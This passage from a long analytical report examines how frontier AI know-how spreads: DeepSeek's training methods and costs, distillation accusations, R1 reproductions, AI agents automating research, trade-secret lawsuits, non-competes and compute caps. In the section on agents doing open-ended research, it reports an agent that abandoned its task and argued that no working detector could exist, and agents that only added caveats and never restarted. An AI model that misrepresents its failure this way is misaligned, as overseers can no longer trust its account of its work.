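Liang told his interviewer that keeping methods secret gives only temporary protection, and that even OpenAI couldn't prevent others from catching up. He said DeepSeek's value was in its team, whose members "accumulate know-how" and form an organisation that can innovate. He thought that technology had no real secrets but that a new team would need time and money to reproduce it.

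This is close to the idea of team knowledge, and DeepSeek's most famous invention fits it. One young researcher thought of a new attention mechanism (the part of a model that relates words to one another) after reviewing how earlier designs had evolved. The company then formed a team, which spent months making it work. Anyone at DeepSeek could use the training cluster without permission, and people worked across groups as they liked.

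Liang has a motive for this account, since a company that gives its models away needs some other reason for investors and recruits to value it. But he has been consistent. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* describes leaked minutes of a 2026 investor meeting in which he repeatedly called his staff "regular people" and credited their success to teamwork. He also said compulsory work should take up no more than half their time.

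### Five models in a year

DeepSeek published five main models between January 2024 and January 2025, and each reused something from an earlier one.

| Model | Paper | Parameters | Training | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM | January 2024 | 67 billion | 2 trillion tokens | The team's own scaling laws |
| V2 | May 2024 | 236 billion, 21 billion active | 8.1 trillion tokens | Latent attention, many small experts |
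| Coder-V2 | June 2024 | Same as V2 | A partly trained V2 plus 6 trillion tokens | Coding and mathematics |
| V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion, 37 billion active | 14.8 trillion tokens | Better balancing of experts, 8-bit training |
| R1 | January 2025 | Same as V3 | V3 plus reinforcement learning | Long reasoning |

DeepSeek's first model beat Llama 2 70B on various benchmarks, and the company said its chat version was better than GPT-3.5. That took roughly half a year from the company's founding, about as long as xAI needed to reach a similar level with veteran founders. DeepSeek had the advantage of inheriting chips, and by late 2023 it could read several good papers on how to train such a model.

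V2 introduced the new attention mechanism, multi-head latent attention. When a language model writes, it stores two lists of numbers, keys and values, for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. In long texts these lists fill the chip's memory. DeepSeek's design stores one much shorter list, from which the model can reconstruct the keys and values. Together with V2's other changes, this cut the stored data by 93.3% compared with the 67-billion-parameter model. V2 also cost 42.5% less to train.

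V3 improved the way a mixture-of-experts model shares out its work. Each of its expert layers has 256 specialised experts, and each token goes to the eight that suit it best. If too many tokens go to the same experts, the others learn little and some chips sit idle. Developers usually discourage this by adding a penalty to the loss, but a large penalty makes the model worse. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company instead picks the eight experts with the highest values of

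*s*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ

Here *s*ᵢ measures how well expert *i* suits the token, and *b*ᵢ is an adjustment. After every training step, the program lowers *b*ᵢ slightly for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The adjustment affects which experts the model uses but not how it weights their outputs, so it does less damage than a penalty.

DeepSeek also trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process than the usual 16-bit ones but less precise. In a preliminary test, its chips added up 8-bit products so imprecisely that some results were off by nearly 2%. An experienced engineer might have already known about this problem, but DeepSeek's engineers learned of it from the test. They fixed it by moving the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 numbers.

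The team learnt by doing the same kind of work repeatedly. It tested latent attention and its mixture-of-experts design on V2 before relying on them for V3, a model almost three times as large. It then trained V3 without rolling back to an earlier checkpoint or hitting an irrecoverable loss spike. All four core contributors to Coder-V2 later became core contributors to R1. By the end of 2024, DeepSeek's staff had gained through their own work much of the experience that other labs get by hiring veterans.

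### What the $5.6 million paid for

V3's training took 2.788 million chip hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with American export rules. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip hour, the training cost $5.576 million. Meta reported about 31 million chip hours for Llama 3.1 405B, which V3 outperformed on most benchmarks.

The figure is plausible for the final run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict about 2.5 million chip hours for a model like V3, and concluded that DeepSeek was still subject to the usual scaling laws. The savings came from activating few parameters for each token and using the chips efficiently.

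But the $5.6 million excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data, according to DeepSeek's report. It also excludes salaries. If the final run used the same share of DeepSeek's research compute as final runs did at OpenAI, MiniMax or Z.ai, the total compute cost would be about $25–58 million. Zegart and Johnston cite experts who put the compute cost closer to half a billion dollars. That figure presumably includes the price of buying chips, which DeepSeek can use for many models.

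A rival that budgeted $5.6 million to catch up would therefore badly underestimate the task. Much of the money left out of that figure paid for the experience DeepSeek gained from V2 and the experiments around it. A new team would have to pay for that experience too, unless it could learn enough from DeepSeek's papers.

### From o1-preview to R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. It said the model had learnt to reason through reinforcement learning and did better when it had longer to think, but kept the method secret. DeepSeek showed a preview of its own reasoning model about ten weeks later and released R1 on 20 January 2025.

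R1 came so quickly partly because DeepSeek had already published the main algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. It is called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each one a reward *r*ᵢ, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

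*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four of 16 answers are correct. Each correct answer gets a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the reasoning in the correct answers more likely and that in the wrong ones less likely. The usual alternative, PPO, also trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a small test in which carefully tuned PPO came close to GRPO, so GRPO's main advantage was saving memory, compute and tuning.

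DeepSeek first applied this to V3's base model without showing it any worked examples, which produced R1-Zero. Over the course of training, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers, and its score on a difficult American mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer as it learnt to check its own work. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so for R1 the team first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples and added further stages. DeepSeek reported that R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's December version of o1.

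The time between the releases of the o1 preview and R1 understates how far DeepSeek was behind OpenAI. OpenAI had trained o1 well before it released the preview, and by the time DeepSeek matched o1 with R1, OpenAI had already shown results from a stronger successor, o3, in December 2024.

### What reached DeepSeek without anyone moving

Published papers were probably the most important way that knowledge reached DeepSeek. Its first model largely followed the design of Meta's Llama, and V3 still used the transformer, which Google researchers had invented. The V3 report also draws on published work about mixture-of-experts models, 8-bit arithmetic and predicting several tokens at once. But DeepSeek invented latent attention itself. Liang thought Llama's design was two generations behind the best and that copying it would not be enough.

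Open-weight models gave DeepSeek working examples to examine and a standard to beat, but they were less useful for learning how to train a larger model.

OpenAI's announcement of o1 may have helped competitors more than its length suggests, because they learned from it that a particular kind of training worked. DeepSeek already had an algorithm, a suitable base model and problems with checkable answers, so it could now devote compute to the idea with much more confidence. Moonshot AI published a similar method with similar results on the same day that DeepSeek published R1. The two labs probably didn't finish together by chance, and the o1 announcement is a likely reason for the timing.

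People can also pass on ideas without changing jobs. In the podcast that Schneider and Hauser published, Shawn Wang said that knowledge of unpublished work spread largely through San Francisco parties, where former classmates and colleagues talk. DeepSeek's staff in Hangzhou had less of this contact, although some had probably studied with people who worked at American labs. Employment records can't rule out such conversations.

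### Did DeepSeek learn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models?

The most disputed channel is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms of use forbid competitors from doing. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they believed to be linked to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface in autumn 2024. In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress that people associated with DeepSeek were still finding ways around its restrictions.

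That month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and attributed about 150,000 of these exchanges to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from IP addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the claims. Both companies also benefit if governments restrict their Chinese competitors.

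DeepSeek gave its fullest reply in a revised version of the R1 paper. It said that V3's base model was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it had not deliberately added such text in the last phase of pretraining. The answers on those pages could explain why V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT, which some users took as proof of copying. But the denial covers only pretraining. R1 was also trained on some of the examples that DeepSeek had used to fine-tune V3, and the reply doesn't establish where all of those came from.

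Distillation is unlikely to account for most of R1's reasoning ability. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could have collected o1's answers and short summaries but not the steps that produced them. R1-Zero's score also rose by 62 percentage points in training that rewarded correct answers and a required format. Text from OpenAI's models may still have given the base model a better start, and DeepSeek acknowledges in its paper that the base model may have learnt from other models indirectly.

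The 150,000 exchanges with Claude could have mattered more than their number suggests, because R1 needed only a few thousand examples to make its output readable. But Anthropic made its accusation 13 months after R1 came out, and did not claim that the exchanges had produced R1. DeepSeek's engineers also couldn't have learned from a chatbot's outputs how to correct the arithmetic on their chips or spread work evenly across a model's 256 experts.

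### How quickly others reproduced R1

DeepSeek published R1's parameters and described its method, which other teams immediately began copying. Within days, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that a model with 3 billion parameters had learnt to check its own answers in a number game, using less than $30 of compute. This confirmed the basic idea but didn't show that it would work on hard problems.

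A group from ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried something harder, starting from a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model made by Alibaba. DeepSeek had reported that this model scored 47% on the mathematics exam after reinforcement learning. The group's first attempt with the published algorithm scored only 30%. After several changes, it reached 50% with half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used. The group published the result in March 2025, two months after R1.

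One of the changes was to the limit on how much a single update can increase a token's probability. If the limit is too tight, the model can't learn quickly from rare but useful steps. DeepSeek later wrote in its revised paper that this limit "plays a crucial role", credited a named researcher with proposing a loose one, and gave the value. The ByteDance and Tsinghua group worked out its own version in at most two months, without anyone from DeepSeek to explain this.

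These reproductions depended on good base models that somebody else had paid to train. They also came from strong groups, and ByteDance had plenty of chips. A team starting from nothing would first have needed a base model like V3. Still, much of R1's advantage disappeared within a few months of publication, whereas the Soviet copy of the American bomb took four years even with stolen documents.

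### Close to the frontier, but not in front

DeepSeek described V4 in a paper in April 2026. Xiaomi, which had hired one of DeepSeek's researchers, had overtaken DeepSeek by June. Moonshot, another Chinese rival, was close to the frontier in July, and its founder did have frontier experience from doing research at Google as a doctoral student.

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag by four months, about the time between o1-preview and R1. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, puts the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. Developers may tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which would make the general lag look shorter than it is on less familiar tasks. Both estimates also leave out the time closed labs spend testing a finished model before they release it.

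Models that are only a few months behind can still be much less capable. On Artificial Analysis's harder tests, the best open-weight models of late October scored about half as high as Claude Fable 5.2.

DeepSeek got within months of the frontier without veterans, which refutes the claim that a lab needs them to do so. But its record is a poor basis for estimating how long other teams would take, because we know about DeepSeek as a result of its unusual success. In the 2024 interview, it was described as one of seven Chinese start-ups building large models, and Liang expected only two or three of the other six to survive.

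DeepSeek's example also doesn't settle whether a lab needs frontier-lab veterans to get ahead of the field. Papers, rival models and news of what works help a follower much more than a leader. DeepSeek has also had fewer chips than its American competitors. Liang said in 2024 that export bans were a bigger problem for the company than money. According to OODA Loop, he said in his 2026 talk to investors that access to compute was the main gap between the United States and China, and that he expected the Americans to stay ahead for now.

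In 2024 Liang also estimated that the best Chinese labs needed four times as much compute as the best foreign labs to get the same result, with a factor of two coming from model design and training and another factor of two from data. If better methods cut the compute needed tenfold each year, that gap equals about seven months of progress. Veterans of frontier labs might have closed part of it, but Liang was guessing about competitors whose methods he couldn't see.

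Testing whether a lab needs veterans to lead the field would require a lab with no veterans and as many chips as Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek could no longer be that lab even if it got the chips, because its own researchers have now spent three years training large models.

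## How fast does a departing researcher's knowledge lose its value?

About four months after OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, DeepSeek roughly matched it and published a paper that gave a good account of how to train such a model. A researcher who left OpenAI on the day of the preview could therefore have given a new employer a head start of only about four months on the training method. The paper did little, though, to reduce the value of what she knew about running a large training project.

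### How reasoning went from secret to commonplace

In November 2023 the press reported that OpenAI had a project called Q*, apparently an early stage of the work that led to o1. OpenAI announced o1-preview ten months later, and DeepSeek and Moonshot published working methods in January 2025.

Someone who left OpenAI in November 2023 could have told a competitor that the approach looked promising, and that tip would have been valuable for ten months. OpenAI's announcement then made it worthless, but the details of the method stayed secret for another four months. Competitors had much less reason to look for the method before the announcement, so a secret may last longest before the lab that has it releases a product that uses it.

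Skill in running this kind of training stayed valuable after the method became public. When Microsoft AI described its model in 2026, several accounts of the method were available, yet the company's early attempts at long runs had still collapsed. An engineer who had kept such a run stable elsewhere could have helped.

A fact can also lose its value while it is still secret, when a better method replaces the one it describes. A lab's fitted scaling numbers lose their value this way.

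Skill and judgment stay useful as long as methods stay similar. Hugging Face's engineers recognised a fault in their training data from a bug they had seen a few years earlier, because models still learned from batches of text in much the same way. But much of the skill of tuning LSTMs lost its value when the transformer replaced them. Skill also loses value when somebody builds it into a tool, as happened with PCR.

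Knowledge of a particular codebase or team is worth little to another employer, even on the day the researcher leaves. The old employer might still value it if the researcher comes back, as Barret Zoph did when OpenAI rehired him, but code and teams change quickly.

### A year away from the frontier

Suppose a researcher who has led a large training run leaves her lab with 40 unpublished facts that a competitor would want. She can't start her new job for twelve months, perhaps because her old employer is paying her to stay away. If outsiders discover half of the remaining secrets every four months, the share still secret after *t* months is

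2^(−*t*/4)

After twelve months that is one-eighth, or five facts. If outsiders need eight months to discover half, 14 facts are still secret.

After a year at home, a researcher who led a large training run at her old lab has out-of-date information. If outsiders always trail the lab by four months, by the end of that year they have reached the level it had in month eight. She knows only what the lab knew when she left, so she has eight months of other people's progress to catch up on. Reading about it should take her weeks rather than months. She can then apply the judgment she gained from leading the run, such as when to wait out a loss spike and when to change the model's design. Few people have that experience, and she loses little of it in a year.

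This calculation assumes that a competitor that matches a lab's results has learned its secrets. Often it hasn't, because it can reach the same performance by another route or by training on the lab's outputs. The calculation also ignores how long a lab uses a method before releasing a product based on it, which may have been ten months or more for reasoning. Some secrets are also harder to discover than others. The last five are likely to be ones that only a very expensive run would reveal, and they could be worth more than the other 35 together.

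The example also assumes that her judgment doesn't fade and that the next large run resembles the last one. A long absence from experiments can weaken judgment somewhat, as the American pause in nuclear testing showed, but after a year away she would probably recover quickly. A big change in how labs do research would be more serious, and AI systems may be causing one.

### How much of the research AI systems already do

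In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, which is level four on Epoch AI's scale from zero to five. Claude had not reached level five, full autonomy, in any of the work Anthropic measured.

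To calculate the figure, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal documents and Slack messages of July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff did these tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A model may not reliably judge how much similar models contribute. The method also depends on written records, and tacit skill leaves few. For example, an engineer who glances at a loss curve and decides to let the run continue may not write anything down.

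In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August the research organisation's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

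Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main channels for technical help, and OpenAI links the decline to agents that are good at troubleshooting its research systems. Collins's laser builders had to get this kind of help from one another. If agents can now give it, a newcomer depends less on experienced colleagues for everyday problems.

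Both companies chose what to measure and publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, objects that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on such voluntary releases.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, had unusual access to Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. But the 1.9 estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Researchers mostly used the models as assistants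 and stayed in control of the work.

### Good engineers with poor judgment

Open-ended research is a better test of judgment because it has no clear answers to check against. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each question went to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and rented chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded what the agents wrote.

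The agents did all the engineering the research needed. They repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one bug, in the software that ran the agents. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

Even so, the authors rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other was supposed to design a way to detect when a model's data had changed. It tried several approaches on artificial examples, and when they failed it argued that no such detector could exist. Automatic reviewers kept telling both agents that their drafts weren't good enough. The agents added caveats but never started again, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

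Neither agent changed direction as Marin did when it decided to redesign its model after small fixes failed, although both had the time and money to do so. On this evidence, agents have taken over a good deal of the skill of getting experiments to run, but much less of the judgment about when to abandon them.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work they were judging. Some of the study's leaders are also known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will come soon, and they disclose this. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own software, and saw most of the same failures. That makes it less likely that poor tools caused the failures, but both companies have since released stronger models.

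Agents' judgment may also be improving. According to gentic.news's summary of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the best model chose a better next step in research sessions than the person did 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. Choosing the next step is a smaller decision than abandoning a project, but researchers learn to make both decisions through experience.

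The automatic reviewers in the NeurIPS experiments found many of the same faults as the human experts. If such reviewers are reliable, developers could use them to train better judgment through reinforcement learning. The experiments can't establish that they are reliable, because both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

### Copying what used to leave in someone's head

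A researcher who changes jobs takes only what she remembers of her failed experiments, but an agent's logs record all of them. Kirgis and colleagues released the logs for one of their two questions, so anyone can now read about each of that agent's failed attempts. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. A thief who copied their logs could learn about far more failures than any departing employee could describe, but would need a good way to search the logs.

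Stolen code may also become easier to use, because agents that are good at engineering could help adapt it to other machines. Stolen model weights could be even more valuable. According to the Indian Express, Anthropic's latest gains came from models it hadn't released, so a thief with enough chips to run them would have research assistants that no outsider could buy.

A new team can also legally get help from AI models. In 2024, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research from its code and data. Anthropic says AI systems had saturated the test fifteen months later. A team with a capable model could therefore turn a public training recipe into a working system with fewer experienced engineers. The rough minimum of one veteran for each main specialty may already be more than a team needs to repeat well-documented work.

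But labs can limit this help. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had restricted its abilities in frontier AI research. Outsiders may have to use weaker or open-weight models while the lab's own staff use the best ones.

Automation also creates new secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that publishing the details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Anthropic's researchers still know the redacted details, so someone who left in late 2026 could tell a competitor how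 to organise research around agents, a kind of secret that hardly existed two years earlier.

### Why judgment may be worth more for now

Agents make good decisions scarcer relative to the work that depends on them. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents at Anthropic spend about 80% of their session time waiting for people. The share of interactive sessions spent setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code.

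Suppose 10% of a lab's experiments produce a useful result, and a researcher with better judgment raises this to 12%. She adds two useful results a year if the lab runs 100 experiments, and 200 if agents allow it to run 10,000. The lab would need enough chips to run them all, and OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink. If chips rather than people already limit the number of experiments, more agents will leave the value of her judgment unchanged.

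Recent hiring at Anthropic fits this argument. Between January 2025 and June 2026 the share of beginners among its new technical staff fell from 27% to 9%, according to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Anthropic says it now gives more weight to independence and the ability to make decisions when it hires. The company was also growing and reorganising quickly, so AI may not be the only cause of the drop.

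If other labs also hire fewer beginners, fewer people will learn to lead large runs. AI researchers may learn faster than nuclear weapon designers did, especially if agents let them try more ideas, but a shortage of beginners now could keep today's veterans valuable for longer. AI systems with good research judgment would shorten that time, and OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

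The change in working methods also weakens the earlier example of a researcher who spends a year away. In February 2026, Claude led less than 1% of the research at Anthropic, and by August it led 26%. A researcher who left in February 2026 and started her next job a year later would still know how to judge a large training run, but she would have little practice directing the agents that now do much of the work.

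## Could a rule against moving keep capability from spreading?

Under trade-secret law, a researcher who leaves a frontier lab may usually keep using her skill, but she may not take her employer's files. The law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. This includes source code and many unpublished facts, such as the settings for a training run. It doesn't include the general skill people gain by doing their jobs, even when that skill is tacit.

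### Files, secrets and job interviews

The United States' case against Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, concerned copied files. Over about a year from May 2022, Ding copied hundreds of confidential documents to a personal cloud account. They described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Nobody could have memorised that much detail. While still at Google, Ding also founded a company in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document in which the company claimed experience with Google's 10,000-chip platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

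In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because the evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. He upheld the trade-secret convictions and on 1 September sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

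A rule against changing jobs would not have prevented this theft, because Ding copied the files while he worked at Google. His lawyers say his company is now defunct, so the files apparently didn't produce a new competitor, though that may be because he was prosecuted.

xAI's dispute with Xuechen Li is closer to the question of what people carry in their heads. Li had helped to train xAI's Grok models. In August 2025 xAI sued him, alleging that he had taken trade secrets to a new job at OpenAI. xAI also claimed that he had admitted the theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. In September Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred him from any work on generative AI at OpenAI, and even from discussing the subject with anyone there. The order would last until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information, as Reuters reported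 in *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI then withdrew its job offer, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a law firm's commentary.

xAI also sued OpenAI, pointing out that eight of its employees had left for OpenAI at around the same time. Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026. heise online's *No plausible claim* quotes her as writing that xAI might have claims against a couple of its former employees but had no plausible one against OpenAI. xAI tried again with a more detailed complaint, which said that Li had revealed secrets in a presentation during his job interviews. He had allegedly prepared slides on which training recipes gave the best results and what problems xAI had found in its models. A competitor would want such facts, including the failures.

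Lin dismissed the new complaint in June, this time without letting xAI amend it. She held in the *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* (US District Court for the Northern District of California) that asking a candidate about past work does not amount to encouraging him to reveal secrets. xAI also hadn't shown that OpenAI's interviewers knew, or should have known, that they were hearing secrets. Even if they had known, merely receiving a secret does not count as acquiring it under the federal law. None of these rulings decided whether Li had taken or revealed anything. When asked in a separate case whether he had shared xAI's secrets with OpenAI, he invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself.

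OpenAI withdrew its offer, so Li never started work there. If he did reveal secrets, he did so in an interview. A rule against moving would therefore have to cover interviews as well as jobs, and it would still miss the conversations in which researchers already exchange news.

An employer in another state might have had a better chance of keeping Li away from a competitor. Many jurisdictions recognise "inevitable disclosure", the argument that someone in a similar new job is bound to use the old employer's secrets. According to Beck Reed Riden, California courts reject it because it would turn an ordinary employment contract into a promise not to compete, which the state has a strong policy against.

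Proving that a competitor used a secret is also hard, because people can rarely tell from a finished model which recipe produced it. Courts sometimes accept suspiciously fast development as evidence. Beck Reed Riden describes a 2019 case in which a new self-driving company demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after an employee left WeRide, a competitor. WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed this independently in that time, and the court granted a preliminary injunction. The same reasoning would be riskier in AI, where veterans can work quickly without stealing anything, as Mistral's first five months suggest.

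### Making people wait

Google DeepMind restricts where people work as well as what they may reveal. It bars some departing staff from joining competitors for months, and some senior researchers for a year on paid leave, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). Google defends the practice as standard, while critics say it may push researchers abroad. Many unpublished facts lose their value within a year, but a researcher who has led large training runs keeps most of her judgment. The competitor also goes without her work for that year, which may matter more than any particular secret.

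To measure how much non-compete clauses reduce job changes, economists have studied places that changed the law on them. Michigan banned enforcement of these clauses until 1985, when legislators repealed the ban, apparently by accident, in a wider reform of competition law. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patent records to track when inventors changed employers before and after the repeal, and compared Michigan with other states that still did not enforce the clauses. Job changes among Michigan's inventors fell by about 8% relative to those states, and by more among specialists in narrow fields.

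Hawaii did the opposite in 2015, banning non-compete clauses for technology workers. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) estimates that job changes rose by 11% and the pay of new hires by 4%.

Both figures probably understate a clause's effect on people who signed one, because they are averages that include people who didn't. But in *Regional Disadvantage?*, Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015) found that the change also made Michigan's inventors more likely to move to states that didn't enforce the clauses, especially those whose work had the most impact. If one country alone restricted its AI researchers, it could lose its best ones in the same way, unless it also stopped them from emigrating.

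### Britain's artisans and the Soviet Union's weapons scientists

Britain tried for about a century to stop skilled workers from taking its industrial methods abroad. A 1718 law punished anyone who recruited artisans for foreign employers, and artisans who ignored an order to come home could lose their property and their rights as British subjects. Later laws banned exports of textile machinery.

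Samuel Slater sailed from Britain to New York anyway in 1789, by most accounts without drawings or models. He had apprenticed under a partner of Richard Arkwright, whose water-powered spinning machines had transformed the British cotton industry. A Rhode Island firm had bought spinning machines but couldn't get them to work well. By the end of 1790, with help from local craftsmen, Slater had machines of Arkwright's type running there. One experienced person had therefore transferred the technology in about a year, to a place that already had money and capable mechanics.

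Arkwright had opened his first water-powered mill in 1771, 19 years before Slater's machines started up. The ban may explain some of that delay, but Americans had also fought a war of independence in the meantime and could buy British cloth. In 1824 a parliamentary committee concluded that no law could stop an artisan who was determined to leave, and that workers resented restrictions that didn't apply to other classes. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration that year but kept controls on machinery until 1843, evidently because it found equipment more practical to control than people.

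After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Western governments tried paying its weapons scientists to stay. They feared that those who had lost their salaries would go to work for countries such as Iran or North Korea. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center, which began paying for civilian research in 1994. The United States also ran similar programmes.

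Ball and Gerber (2005) surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*. About 20% said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, and scientists with Western grants were less likely to say so. This suggests that the grants made scientists less willing to go, but some may not have answered honestly, and the grants may have gone to scientists who already had Western contacts and less interest in those four countries.

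Much of the money went to people who posed little risk. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, reviewed one of the American programmes and found that more than half of the scientists in the projects it examined had not claimed any weapons experience. The mass departure that governments feared never happened, but family ties and Russian security controls may have prevented it as much as the grants did.

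Small grants attracted Russian scientists because their institutes often paid them very little. AI researchers have much better alternatives, so persuading them to stay would cost far more per person.

### A joint project when anyone can buy chips

Suppose governments reserve frontier development for a joint international project, close the companies' own frontier programmes, and forbid the companies' former researchers to train large models for anyone else. The effect of the ban on researchers would depend on whether outsiders could still buy chips.

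If they could, an outsider without veterans could pay for the experiments that would teach its staff much of the same know-how. In the earlier example based on OpenAI's 2024 spending, recruits who let a new lab skip half of the exploration saved it $2.25 billion. Without them, the lab has to spend that money, which delays it by

delay = cost of the extra experiments / compute spending per year

An outsider that spends $2.5 billion a year would face a delay of about 11 months, and one that spends $10 billion a year would face a delay of less than three months. Real delays would be longer, because some experiments can't start until others have finished, and new staff need time to learn from the results. The assumption that recruits would save half the exploration is also a guess.

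The rule would thus delay outsiders, much as Dennis found that missing know-how slows weapons programmes without stopping them. It would least delay the richest outsiders, which could also afford the largest models. A delay of a few months could still help if governments used it to persuade another country to join or to finish testing a dangerous model. Otherwise, the project would only postpone the competition.

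### A joint project when compute is capped

Suppose the agreement also forbids anyone outside the project from using more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model. An Nvidia H100 chip can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 1,000 of them would reach this limit in about 29 days. The table compares the teams by effective compute, with the efficiency of public methods set at 1.

| Team | Efficiency | Training compute | Effective compute | Chips for a 29-day run |
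|---|---|---|---|---|
| No veterans, at the cap | 1 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 1,000 |
| Veterans, at the cap | 4 | 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1,000 |
| Veterans, at a quarter of the cap | 4 | 2.5 × 10²³ | 10²⁴ | 250 |

A team with veterans could obey the cap and still train a model that anyone else would need four times the permitted compute to train. If governments had set the cap just below the level they considered dangerous, the team could cross that level legally.

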